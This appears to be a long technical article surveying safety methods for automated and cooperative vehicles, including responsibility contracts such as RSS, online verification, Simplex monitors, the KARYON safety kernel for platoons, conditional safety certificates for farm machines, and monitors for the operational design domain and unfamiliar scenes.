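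The rear car would also be to blame under RSS, even though its software may have done everything correctly with the numbers it had. RSS requires the car to keep its distance and to brake by at least 4 m/s², and it cannot brake that hard on ice.

RSS allows different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, but the car has to detect the ice before the gap is too short to correct. Always assuming ice would be safe, but it would more than halve the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries almost 1,600 cars an hour at the shorter gap and about 700 at the longer one.

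### From pairs of cars to all traffic

A car on a real road has contracts with several neighbours at once, whose duties could conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues choose the duties so that they don't. In a single lane, each duty only sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so a car that obeys the strictest limit satisfies them all.

They show how a small, well-meant addition to the rules would stop engineers from checking the cars in pairs. Suppose a front car also had to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind. A car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time, and engineers would have to analyse all the cars together. Without such contradictions, the proof for each pair extends to all the cars on a multi-lane road, so none of them collide if every car responds as RSS requires.

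Bozga and Sifakis use a similar argument to design an autopilot for their three types of configuration (open road, merge and crossing). In their earlier work, a central program allocated space to the vehicles, but here each car calculates its own free space. This is a stretch of its route ahead that ends at or before the next vehicle or signal it must be able to stop for.

The proof relies on two conditions. Every car must be able to brake to a halt within its own free space, and no two free spaces may overlap. If both conditions hold at one moment and every car follows its driving policy for one short time step, both still hold at the next moment. Traffic that starts out safe therefore stays safe, regardless of the number of vehicles or the layout of the map.

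Traffic rules determine which piece of road each car gets, and each car is responsible only for driving safely within its own piece. Bozga and Sifakis call this rights-based responsibility. It makes the problem much smaller because a car on a main road does not have to work out what every car waiting in the side streets might do. Those cars are required to stay out of its way.

A car at a yield sign has to check that it can meet this duty before it crosses. If V is the speed limit on the main road, t the time the car needs to get across, B(V) the braking distance from speed V, and D the distance to the nearest approaching vehicle, it may go only if

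V·t + B(V) ≤ D.

With a speed limit of 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), a crossing time of 4 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the approaching vehicle must be at least 56 + 24.5 = 80.5 metres away. At the limit, it covers 56 metres while the other car crosses, which leaves the 24.5 metres it needs to stop.

If the road looks empty, the car assumes that a vehicle is arriving at the speed limit from just beyond the part it can see. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a car at the yield sign that can see only 60 metres of the main road will never find the required 80.5 metres, and will wait forever. The theorem does not rule this out, because it proves only a safety property.

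The same is true at a junction where every arm has a stop sign. Under the policy, the car that stopped first goes first, but the model leaves out the case where two cars stop at the same instant. Bozga and Sifakis suggest settling such ties with a fixed order of priority among the arms. Without one, four cars that arrive together remain stuck.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Bozga and Sifakis assume in their proof that a separate perception system supplies a correct map of the positions and speeds of the obstacles around the car and the state of the signals. They also assume that all vehicles strictly obey the traffic rules and stay within their free spaces. These are large assumptions, since missed construction zones and drivers who run dead signals are among the dangers people most want protection from.

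Some of the smaller assumptions can also fail in ordinary driving. One is that the autopilot has the correct braking distance for every speed, but ice changes that distance. Another is that any stretch of road the car could see a moment ago is still visible. A lorry can block that view without breaking any traffic rule.

Another assumption is completeness, which means that the policies for the three types of configuration are enough to drive safely in all circumstances. A police officer waving cars through a red light is a good test of this assumption.

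The model contains stop signs, yield signs, traffic lights and speed limits, but no police officers. At a traffic light, its policy lets a car go only if the light is green, the car can reach the line before a yellow light would turn red, the car can get across before the cross traffic gets a green light, and no vehicle is moving through the junction. If an officer waves the car through on red, the first condition fails, so the car stays stopped. This is safe, but the car disobeys the officer and blocks everyone behind it.

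The reverse case is worse. The car has a green light, but the officer is holding its lane back and waving the cross traffic through on red. If the junction is briefly empty, all the policy's conditions can be true, so the car sets off just as a human driver enters from the side. The proof rules out this collision by assuming that crossing routes never have a green light together and that everyone stops at red. The second assumption is false here because the human driver is correctly obeying the officer.

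The perception system could help by reporting the officer as a traffic light, with a raised hand for red and a wave for green, but the policy also needs two durations, how long the yellow light lasts and how long all the lights then stay red. With three seconds of yellow and two of red in every direction, a car may go if it can reach the line within three seconds and clear the junction within five. An officer doesn't give either duration. If the designer sets both to zero, the car can never go, and any larger figure is a new assumption about how officers behave.

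The three types of configuration pass this test, since a junction with an officer is still a crossing, but the list of things that can direct a car fails it. An engineer could add officers, construction workers and helpful passers-by to the list, but would have to think of each of them first.

### Ranked promises and blame

A contract can also rank a car's priorities instead of fixing a distance. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) gives each car a ranked list of properties, such as safety, then avoiding deadlock, then obeying the law. The car compares its possible actions by the highest-ranked property first and moves down the list only to break ties.

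For the four cars that all yield to the right, waiting is safe and lawful but leaves them stuck. A car can safely end the deadlock by carefully moving out of turn, though this breaks the yield rule. Since both actions are safe and ending the deadlock takes priority over obeying the yield rule, the car may break the rule.

They call a ranking consistent if it leaves only one way to compare any two sets of satisfied properties. A ranking may not be consistent if the designer ranks only some of the properties against one another. They prove that a ranking is consistent if every path from its lowest properties to its highest has the same number of steps. Completeness is only a matter of degree here, and a ranking that covers more properties is more complete. This claim is more modest than Bozga and Sifakis's, and the case of an officer does not refute it.

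The assumptions about other drivers are more realistic too. Each car assumes that the others will not make a collision inevitable and will often, but not always, obey the law. It guarantees that it will not make a collision inevitable and will obey the law except to avoid a collision or to get out of a deadlock safely. A group's contracts are compatible if each car's guaranteed behavior falls within what all the others assume. A car's action is blameworthy if it breaks the car's guarantee, thereby makes another car's assumption false, and causes an unwanted result.

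Even cars that know one another's rankings may not be able to predict one another's actions. In one of the paper's examples, debris blocks a car's lane. The car can wait or pass on the wrong side of the road, while an oncoming car can keep its speed or accelerate. If the first car passes, the second does best to keep its speed, and if the second accelerates, the first does best to wait. Either combination works, but the cars crash if the first passes while the second accelerates. The paper's suggested solution is for the cars to communicate or follow a convention, such as the earlier rule of yielding to the right.

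In another of their examples, two cars approach a yellow light. The first wrongly believes the light is about to turn red, and slows down. The second correctly expects it to stay yellow, assumes the first car knows this too, and drives on, and the two collide. The collision is hard to blame on anyone, because each car took the action its ranking favoured, given what it believed. If the second car was following the first, a gap that satisfied RSS would have prevented the collision, because that gap allows for the front car braking for any reason, including a mistaken one.

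### Checking each plan before driving it

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has the car prove its safety again and again while it drives. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. For every other road user, the software computes all the places that the user could reach in the next few seconds, given physical limits and the traffic rules. This is set-based prediction. The earlier calculation that a car would be between 6.25 and 26 metres further on after two seconds is a simple case of it.
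2. The software takes the first part of the motion that the car intends and adds an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as standing still. The added part is a fail-safe trajectory.
3. It checks whether the space that the car would occupy overlaps with any place that another road user could reach at the same time.
4. If there is no overlap, the car starts on the plan and the cycle begins again. If the software cannot find a plan that passes, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the last plan that did.

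The car therefore always has a checked emergency plan, as long as it starts with one. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this as an induction and points out a trade-off between comfort and caution. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 1.25 seconds, while gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 5 seconds, so the software must predict four times as far ahead. The distance a road user can stray from a steady course grows with the square of the time, so it becomes sixteen times as large. If emergency stops must be comfortable, the software will often find no plan that passes the safety check.

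The check does not depend on how the car chose its intended motion. Pek and colleagues argue that companies would need to certify only the safety layer, a few thousand lines of code in the prototypes, and could change the planner freely. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this approach to a large language model that makes the driving decisions. Such a model's choices are especially hard to predict, but the safety layer limits where they can take the car. The guarantee holds only if other road users behave consistently with the traffic rules and models that the designers assumed.

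*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this kind of guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as the others follow the traffic rules.

In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) tried the method on real vehicles. In a car park, a test car received planned paths that ignored pedestrians. When a pedestrian stood in its way, the software could not verify a new plan, and the car stopped. It drove on after the pedestrian walked away.

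The researchers also drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times in March 2019. The software made its predictions live, but they computed the car's own plans afterwards from the recordings because they did not yet have official approval. The planner found a safe plan in all but a few situations. In one of the exceptions, the software lacked the right-of-way rules for the junction, so it had to allow for an oncoming car turning across its path.

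To account for road users it cannot see, the software places phantom ones at the edges of its view and predicts their movements too. At one simulated Munich junction, it added three vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. Planning around so many phantoms can make a car slow. In *Don't double it*, Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to infer where hidden road users are and to avoid predicting the same one twice. Such estimates could make cars less overcautious at blind corners, but a worst-case bound would then depend on a network that can miss a hidden road user.

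### When another driver breaks a rule

The Munich software at first assumes that all road users obey the rules. When it detects one breaking a rule, it drops or loosens that assumption for that road user only, and the predicted area grows.

Speeding has a fairly mild effect on how far the software calculates a car could travel. By default, the software assumes that nobody drives at more than 1.2 times the speed limit, so where the limit is 50 km/h, a car can cover at most 50 metres in three seconds. If the software measures a car at 72 km/h, it raises the assumed maximum to slightly more than that, and the distance grows to about 64 metres.

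Leaving the permitted part of the road has a much larger effect, because the software calculates most of its other limits along the lanes. Without a lane, a cyclist's predicted position depends only on a maximum acceleration of 3.5 m/s² in any direction. After one second, the cyclist may be anywhere within 1.75 metres of where steady riding would have taken them. After three seconds, the radius is almost 16 metres, which covers the full width of most streets. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the tool behind these predictions, notes that larger predicted areas leave the car less room to drive.

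During the drives near Munich, the software had to drop the lane and road assumptions for 31% of the 4,770 recorded cyclists, compared with 2.3% of motor vehicles. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of their assumptions to uncertain measurements or gaps in the map, such as a missing lane for a cyclist, rather than to bad behaviour. An incomplete map can therefore cause a car to lose much of its room even when everyone around it obeys the law.

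The wider prediction protects the car only after it detects the violation. Before then, the car had checked its current emergency manoeuvre against the smaller area, so if an oncoming driver suddenly swerves across the centre line, that manoeuvre may lead into the driver's path. The software may or may not find a new plan that avoids the wider area. For inevitable collisions, Koschi and Althoff recommend a separate mode that reduces the harm.

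### Three outcomes of a broken assumption

A car can sometimes stay safe even when another road user doesn't behave as expected. In a simulation by Pek and colleagues, a pedestrian crosses against a red light about 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car avoids a collision because its emergency manoeuvre already allowed for any feasible movement by the pedestrian, lawful or not. Luck can also prevent a collision. At the yield sign, the crossing car assumed that an approaching vehicle 80.5 metres away would drive at no more than 14 m/s. If that vehicle drives at 20 m/s, it covers 80 metres in the four seconds that the crossing takes and misses the other car by half a metre, but at 21 m/s it arrives before the other car has cleared its path.

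In other cases the contract only determines who is to blame. This table applies the RSS formula to two cars travelling at 20 m/s and gives the highest speed at which the rear car could hit the front one.

| What happens | Gap kept | Gap needed | Speed of impact | Who broke a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², as assumed | 40.4 m | 40.4 m | none | nobody |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 40.4 m | 45.4 m | 6 m/s | front car |
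| Rear car is on ice | 40.4 m | 95.5 m | 15 m/s | rear car |
| Front car promises at most 4 m/s² but brakes at 8 m/s² | 15.4 m | 40.4 m | 12 m/s | front car |

RSS treats pedestrians in the same way. A car with a green light may pass someone waiting at a crossing at normal speed. If that person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. This rule helps a court or an insurer assign responsibility, but it does not protect the pedestrian.

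A contract of the form "if A, then G" guarantees nothing when A is false, so a car can satisfy it and still crash. If the officer directs a human driver through a red light and the driver hits a robotaxi that has a green light, the driver has obeyed the officer and the robotaxi has followed its policy. The theorem no longer rules out this crash, and it doesn't identify who caused it.

Designers can move some cases from the last group to the first by assuming less about how other road users behave. The pedestrian in the simulation survived because the car did not rely on people obeying red lights. But if a car were equally cautious about other drivers, it would have to approach every green light ready to stop.

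## When should a group stop relying on cooperation?

Designers can prepare for a failed assumption by giving a vehicle several contracts, each with weaker assumptions than the one before. For example, lorries that drive close together to save fuel could have one safety proof for the short gap and another for the longer gap they need when their radios fail. They would also need a reliable way to detect that an assumption has failed and a safe way to switch to the longer gap together.

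KARYON, an EU-funded research project of the early 2010s, developed an architecture for deciding when to stop relying on cooperation. In *A kernel-based architecture for safe cooperative vehicular functions*, Casimiro, Rufino and colleagues (2014) give every cooperative function several modes, or levels of service, each with its own conditions for safe use. A small, well-verified component called the safety kernel picks the highest level whose conditions currently hold.

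### What the safety kernel does

Engineers usually make a control system safe by setting limits on how wrong a measurement may be and how late it may arrive. *Safety Kernel for Cooperative Sensor-Based Systems* (Da Costa, Craveiro and colleagues, 2013) describes this as very hard or even impossible for vehicles that depend on wireless links and many sources of sensor data. A limit that covers every possible delay is too large to be useful, and some delays will exceed a smaller one.

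KARYON therefore divides a vehicle's system along what the project calls the hybridization line. The components above the line are complex and may be late or wrong. They include the radio, the software that interprets sensor data, and the planner. Engineers can prove the timing of the few simple components below the line, which include the kernel. The version that da Costa and colleagues describe also gives each program fixed slices of processor time and its own area of memory, so a planner that crashes or runs late cannot hold up the kernel.

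The kernel compares safety rules, which engineers write at design time, with health data it collects while the vehicle drives. The rules state what each level requires. For instance, close following might require a position error below one metre and messages less than 0.3 seconds old. The health data includes information such as how accurate each sensor is and when the last message arrived. If the messages are 0.4 seconds old, close following is no longer available, and the kernel selects the next level down. The lowest level must work without the radio, because the vehicle falls back to it when the radio fails.

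With this design, engineers only have to prove that the kernel detects radio failures in time, not that the radio always works. But the kernel can choose the wrong level if the health data is wrong. For example, the car will stay at a level it should have left if a camera with a dirty lens still reports high accuracy.

### Watching the car or watching its instruments

An older design, the Simplex architecture, also keeps a simple backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that the backup should work differently from the main controller, because a copy would have the same design faults and could fail in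 the same situations.

Suppose a car is approaching a stop line at 10 m/s. It can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², and its monitor checks ten times a second. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates until the next check, which takes the car 1.0 metres further and raises its speed to 10.3 m/s. It then needs 10.3² / 16 = 6.6 metres to stop. So if the line is less than about 7.6 metres away, the monitor must switch to the safe controller now, because by the next check the car may be unable to stop in time.

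The Simplex monitor checks the system under control, here the car's speed and its distance from the line, while a KARYON kernel checks the instruments. If fog makes the measured distance three metres too long, the Simplex monitor uses the wrong distance in its calculation and switches too late, but the kernel can lower the level because the sensor has become less accurate. If the instruments are working but a bug in the planner drives the car at the line, the Simplex monitor acts and the kernel does not. The two designs therefore catch different faults, and a car could use both.

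Much of the work on Simplex concerns when to switch. A monitor that switches early makes less use of the better controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares ways to set the threshold. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which leaves little work for run time, or have the computer prove each case as it comes up, which is less restrictive but can take too long on a small processor. Some designs have several layers of fallback instead of one.

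Simplex has become more relevant with machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a layer that acts during operation, because design, testing and verification cannot guarantee that a system that uses machine learning will behave only as engineers anticipated. In a group, however, a car that switches controllers on its own may become unpredictable to the cars around it. *CoSafe* addresses this by planning its replacement paths jointly, while KARYON has all the vehicles in a group use the same level.

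### Three cars and three levels

Morales-Ponce and colleagues, who worked on KARYON, illustrate this with three levels for a platoon, a line of closely spaced vehicles. The high level requires accurate positions and speeds, the medium level only accurate speeds, and the low level neither. At the low level, each car uses ordinary adaptive cruise control and relies on its own sensors. Lower levels have longer gaps between vehicles and allow harder acceleration and braking.

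They leave the gaps and limits as symbols, but the RSS formula can supply some. With the same figures as before (20 m/s, half a second to respond, and at least 4 m/s² of braking by the car behind), the gap depends on how hard the car in front may brake:

| Level | What it requires | Hardest braking allowed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | accurate positions and speeds | 4 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| Medium | accurate speeds | 5 m/s² | 25.4 m |
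| Low | each car's own sensors | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |

The cars divide time into rounds of 0.26 seconds. In each round, every car sends the highest level it can support, and in the next round they all use the lowest level that anyone sent. If a car misses a message, it drops to the low level and sends "low" in the following round.

Three cars start at the high level. In round 1 the middle car's position readings become unreliable, and later the rear car misses a message.

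| Round | What happens | Front car | Middle car | Rear car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle car's position readings degrade | high | high | high |
| 2 | Middle car sends "medium" | high | high | high |
| 3 | All use the lowest level sent | medium | medium | medium |
| 10 | Rear car misses a message | medium | medium | medium |
| 11 | Rear car drops and sends "low" | medium | medium | low |
| 12 | All are at the low level | low | low | low |

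The sensor fault never splits the group, because all the cars receive the same information and change level at the same moment. They spend up to half a second at a level the middle car no longer supports, so the high level needs enough margin to cover that delay. The lost message splits the group for one round.

### Why the split lasts only one round

The other cars cannot detect in round 10 that the rear car missed a message. In round 11, the rear car sends "low". The front car drops to the low level whether or not it receives this message, because missing a message also makes it drop. All the cars are therefore at the low level in round 12, however many messages get lost.

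The two generals argument shows that no procedure can guarantee that the cars are always in the same mode. Morales-Ponce and colleagues therefore tolerate one round of disagreement and give the cars a default that any of them can impose on the rest by sending a warning or falling silent. An ordinary consensus procedure, in which all members must settle on one of the values they proposed, has no such default. If messages fail too often, its members can disagree for any number of rounds in a row. With the default, disagreement lasts at most one round under any pattern of message losses, but the cars spend more time at the low level when the connection is bad.

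The bound applies to each disagreement separately. If the rear car missed a message in every second round, the cars would disagree in one round, agree on the low level in the next, and then disagree again. No disagreement would last more than one round, but the cars would disagree in half of the rounds.

The proof assumes that the cars share a clock, for example through GPS, and that each car has correct information about who belongs to the group and how accurate its own sensors are. It also assumes that a message arrives within a fixed time or not at all, so its conclusion might not hold if a message arrived late but looked current.

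Longer rounds leave more time to repeat each message, so the vehicles drop to a lower level less often, but each disagreement lasts longer. In simulations with two to eight vehicles and about 15% of radio packets lost, groups of at least four all agreed on the highest level more than 98% of the time when rounds lasted at least 0.26 seconds. Larger groups did better because the vehicles also pass on one another's messages.

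An hour contains almost 14,000 such rounds, so even at 98% the group could spend about 280 of them below the top level. The basic protocol lets the group move back up after a single good round. In one simulation with frequent failures, vehicles switched back and forth between levels. A designer would probably want the cars to wait for several good rounds before closing up again.

### Does everyone have to drop?

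One bad link between two cars makes the whole group give up close following. Le Lann (2017), in *Safe Automated Driving on Highways*, proposes splitting the group at that link instead. Neighbouring vehicles exchange regular signals, and if the link between two of them fails, the car behind the break slows down until it has a safe gap. The two parts then continue as separate groups. In a line of ten cars, one gap has to grow instead of nine. This works if each car needs messages only from its direct neighbours, but not if the last car's gap depends on data from the first.

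Le Lann also objects to judging such protocols by time alone. He argues that a standard requiring emergency messages to arrive within a tenth of a second is meaningless unless it also specifies how many messages may get lost and how far the vehicles travel meanwhile. He proposes that cars should reach agreement before any of them has moved two car slots, or about 14 metres. In the example, the last car drops within two rounds, or 0.52 seconds, of the start of the round with the lost message. The cars cover 10.4 metres in that time at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s they cover 15.6 metres and exceed the limit.

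### What the scaled vehicles showed

The KARYON researchers built a pilot system on Gulliver, a test-bed of scaled vehicles with sensors and radios. Casimiro, Morales and colleagues (2014), in *Vehicular coordination via a safety kernel in the gulliver test-bed*, describe four components that work together in it:

- a local map, which combines each vehicle's own sensor data with data from others to locate nearby objects;
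- the safety kernel;
- an evaluator, through which the vehicles agree on a common level;
- a driver manager, which adjusts how the vehicle plans its path to suit that level.

Morales-Ponce and colleagues also showed that the driver manager could use path planners similar to existing ones, so a manufacturer might not have to design a new planner for each level. They report demonstrating coordinated lane changes and junction crossings on the test-bed.

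This is good evidence that the parts fit together and run on real hardware, but weak evidence about safety on a road. Small vehicles are light and stop quickly, and the test-bed has no drivers who cut in or brake without warning. A demonstration also cannot show that the safety rules are right, because the engineers who wrote them chose what to demonstrate.

### The gap takes longer than the decision

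The cars in the example agree on the low level within about half a second, but they are then only 25.4 metres apart. To widen the gap to 40.4 metres, the middle car has to fall back 15 metres from the front car, which takes at least 7.5 seconds if it drives 2 m/s slower. The rear car has to fall back 30 metres, so it must drive 4 m/s slower than the front car to finish at the same time.

The new braking limit is dangerous during those seconds. If the middle car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it enters the low level, the rear car, 25.4 metres behind, can hit it at about 11 m/s (39 km/h). The cars should therefore lengthen the gaps before they lift the braking limit. When they return to the higher level, they should apply the stricter limit before they close the gaps. Since the radio may be down, the cars have to agree beforehand how long to keep the old limit.

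This still leaves several seconds in which a car can't safely brake at full force for a child in the road. Morales-Ponce and colleagues describe a similar case with three cars. The middle car loses contact with the rear car and, a little later, with the front car, just as the front car brakes for a pedestrian. Their protocol helps because all three cars have already started to open their gaps after the first loss. But if the two losses are less than two rounds apart, the cars don't have time to do this. Morales-Ponce and colleagues say that every application that relies on communication has the same problem.

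Opening the gaps also requires empty road. In a lane full of cars at the high level, with 15.4 metres between them, no car can fall back without pushing into the one behind. The cars can instead slow down until 15.4 metres is enough for the low level, which by the same formula happens at about 10.6 m/s. A radio failure would then nearly halve the whole lane's speed, and widespread interference could slow every platoon in range at once.

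Mair and Althoff (2023), in *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning*, present a protocol that checks the commands of whatever controller the vehicle uses, intervenes only when necessary, and stays safe if communication fails. A second protocol protects the vehicles while they negotiate a common braking limit, and again when a vehicle joins or leaves and the limit has to change.

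Other researchers study the transition itself. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) proves that, if the leader drives within assumed limits, a line of vehicles can keep a safe distance while a gap is changing and returns to normal cooperative driving once the leader holds a steady speed.

Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulated lost packets together with sudden braking at a merging lane. All the settings they compared were string stable, meaning that disturbances shrink along the line of vehicles, but some kept the vehicles further apart than others. Some settings also saved more fuel but were less safe. An engineer who checks only for string stability could therefore choose one of the less safe settings.

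### Longer gaps for a weaker signal

Three levels are a coarse scale for a radio link, because a link can slow down without failing completely. In 2015, Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues proposed an intermediate mode for cooperative cruise control. When a car stops receiving the acceleration of the car ahead by radio, it estimates that acceleration from its own sensors. The estimate is less accurate than a radio message but better than having none, so the car needs a longer gap than with the radio and a shorter one than with ordinary cruise control.

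Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, make the gap between vehicles depend on message delay. Their test vehicles take 1.2 seconds to adapt to a change of speed, so a vehicle without a radio has to stay 1.2 seconds behind the one in front. A radio lets it start reacting to a vehicle two places ahead, which gives it two gaps' worth of time. If messages take τ seconds to arrive, the two gaps together must be at least 1.2 + τ seconds.

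Suppose the vehicle in front keeps a gap of 0.8 seconds and the one behind it wants to do the same. Together they have 1.6 seconds, which is enough for delays of up to 0.4 seconds. Beyond that, the gap has to grow:

| State of the radio link | Gap the vehicle needs |
|---|---|
| Delay of up to 0.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Delay of 0.6 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
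| No connection | 1.2 seconds |

The design allows for delays of up to 0.6 seconds. If the formula also holds beyond that, a delay of 0.8 seconds would require a gap of 1.2 seconds, the same as with no radio. The vehicle would then gain nothing from cooperation and might as well stop relying on it.

Böhm and colleagues tried this with four one-tenth-scale vehicles and artificial delays. When the delay first rose, the vehicles compensated by changing the weights they gave to messages from the vehicles ahead. When it rose further, the last vehicle lengthened its gap, then shortened it again after the delay fell.

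The researchers proved that each vehicle's control stays stable while the delay varies, but they showed that the vehicles avoid collisions only when the delay is constant and the gaps have settled. Changing the gap is again the hard part. A vehicle that does so must also notify all the vehicles behind it, over the same network whose poor quality caused the change. In practice, the vehicles would also need a way to ignore brief fluctuations so that the gaps don't keep changing, which the researchers leave to future work.

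Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Uncertainty Aware Autonomous Cooperative Planning*, apply a sliding scale to perception. Each vehicle's detection software gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the safety margin around an obstacle is

minimum distance + (1 − confidence) × largest detection error.

Vehicles share their detections, and each uses the most confident one it receives. With a minimum distance of 2 metres and a largest error of 5 metres, a vehicle whose own confidence is 0.6 would keep 4 metres away from an obstacle. If another vehicle reports the same obstacle with a confidence of 0.9, that distance shrinks to 2.5 metres. If the connection then fails, the distance returns to 4 metres.

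The scale avoids sudden jumps between levels, and the method did better than the alternatives in simulation. But a confidence score is not a proven bound, because a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong detection. Since every car adopts the detection with the highest confidence, one such error can shrink every car's margin.

### Machines that meet for the first time

The three cars can combine their levels because they share the same list, but machines from different makers may not share one. This problem arose on farms before it arose on roads. A tractor pulls a round baler to roll up hay, and the baler can take over the tractor's speed and steering and stop it when a bale is full. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, explain that the products on sale worked only for pairs of tractor and baler that the manufacturers had analysed together. Covering every combination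 of twenty kinds of tractor and thirty kinds of baler would mean analysing 600 pairs.

Under one proposed scheme, each machine carries a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, that other machines can read. A ConSert is a contract that lists several guarantees in order of preference, along with the conditions for each. Some conditions are demands, which another machine has to satisfy with a guarantee of its own. Others are runtime evidence, such as a temperature or a position, that the machine can check for itself. Safety experts examine the whole argument at design time, leaving only the conditions for the machines to check when they meet.

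One hazard with the baler is that the tractor might start moving by itself while people stand nearby. Near housing, where bystanders are more common, the safeguards against this have to meet a stricter grade than they do in remote fields. The baler can therefore offer three guarantees:

1. If the tractor's safeguards meet the stricter grade, the baler may use full automation everywhere.
2. If they meet only the lower grade, it may use full automation in certain areas, which it identifies by GPS and a map.
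3. If neither condition holds, it may do very little, and may not steer the tractor or set it moving from a standstill.

*Overture*, a guide to ConSerts from Fraunhofer IESE, one of the institutes that helped develop them, distinguishes two checks. When machines first connect, software tests whether their certificates are compatible in principle. If a lorry requires message delays of at most 100 milliseconds and its partner guarantees at most 50, they match. While the machines work together, each one keeps checking its evidence and reports which guarantees it can still give to the others. If delays rise to 150 milliseconds, the partner withdraws its guarantee, and the lorry must leave a longer gap.

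The monitors take a majority vote over recent readings to avoid reacting to every stray one. With a window of three readings, a single false alarm has no effect, but a real fault also goes undetected until the second bad reading.

The machines can only match services and safety properties that have common names, so an industry has to standardise these first. A baler's certificate can't require protection from a danger that the standard doesn't include. Schneider and colleagues also list uncertain or only partly observable evidence as an open problem. That problem is larger on a road, where most of the vehicles around a platoon have no certificate.

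### Healthy sensors in the wrong lane

All these methods respond to faults in sensors, timing or messages. They show that a level is safe only in the traffic contexts that engineers considered when they wrote its rules. If a human driver cuts into the 25-metre gap between two cars at the medium level, the car behind is now following a driver who has not agreed to brake gently. Engineers can foresee this and add a rule that the car behind must treat that driver's car as it would at the low level.

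They may not foresee everything, though. Suppose the three cars approach a row of cones that closes their lane, and their software fails to recognise it, as Waymo's may have done. Every sensor is working within its limits and every message arrives on time, so the kernels select the high level. The cars, still cooperating, drive into the construction zone 15.4 metres apart.

Dropping to the low level wouldn't help much, because it changes how closely the cars follow one another but not where they may go. An engineer can write a rule for cones, like the one for housing in the baler's certificate, but the baler will still use full automation next to a new playground that isn't on its map. To drop a level because the situation is wrong, a car must first detect that the scene is unfamiliar, and it can't do that just by confirming that its instruments work.

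## How can a vehicle tell that its rules no longer fit, and what should it do?

A vehicle that encounters a situation its designers didn't plan for has to detect this and then react without making things worse.

### Watching the operational design domain

The simplest check compares the surroundings with the written operational design domain (ODD), which might exclude heavy snow. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks this check into steps for automated lorries that drive between depots. A lorry has to measure each condition correctly, detect from the measurements that it has left its ODD, and carry out a manoeuvre that limits the risk. Engineers need evidence for every step, such as how often the lorry misses snowfall.

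An ODD can list hundreds of conditions, and training a separate detector for each would take enormous effort. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, could recognise the conditions instead. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, including types of road marking, kinds of weather and signs that are hard to read. Given a plain list of all 232, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the right condition in 40% of the photographs. Its accuracy rose to 59% when the researchers divided the list among five specialised prompts, and to 73% when each prompt also required step-by-step reasoning. When the model first had to determine the type of road and then consider only conditions that fit that type, its accuracy was only 22%, because mistakes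 in the first step carried over to the second.

Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for an onboard monitor, but good enough for checking a route in advance. In a second test, with more common objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of them, but 29% of its detections were false. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of its detections were false. The researchers preferred GPT-4o because a false detection can trigger an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic. Both models were old by late 2026 and newer ones may do better, but designers will still have to weigh missed conditions against unnecessary stops.

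Even a perfect ODD monitor would miss some unfamiliar situations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. An ODD monitor could be expected to flag a Chinese sign, which is outside the car's ODD. But it could not be expected to flag a sign inside the ODD that the detector had failed to learn, whether because the sign is rare and few training images included it or because of how the engineers set up the training.

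This mismatch is hard to avoid. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Novelty detectors, also called out-of-distribution detectors, compare what a vehicle senses with its training data instead of with a written list. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a typical design, which reduces a driving model's internal representation of each training scene to 128 numbers and fits a few dozen overlapping clusters to the results. A new scene gets a high novelty score if it lies far from all the clusters.

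Other detectors look for single unfamiliar objects. They are needed because an ordinary perception model has to give everything one of the labels it was trained on. In an example from *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), such a model labels an armchair on the road as "road". The paper's detector learns from artificial anomalies, made by raising random patches of the road surface in recorded laser scans. On a test with real road hazards, it reached an average precision of 61%, more than ten times the previous best. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the true cases first. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of true cases in the data.

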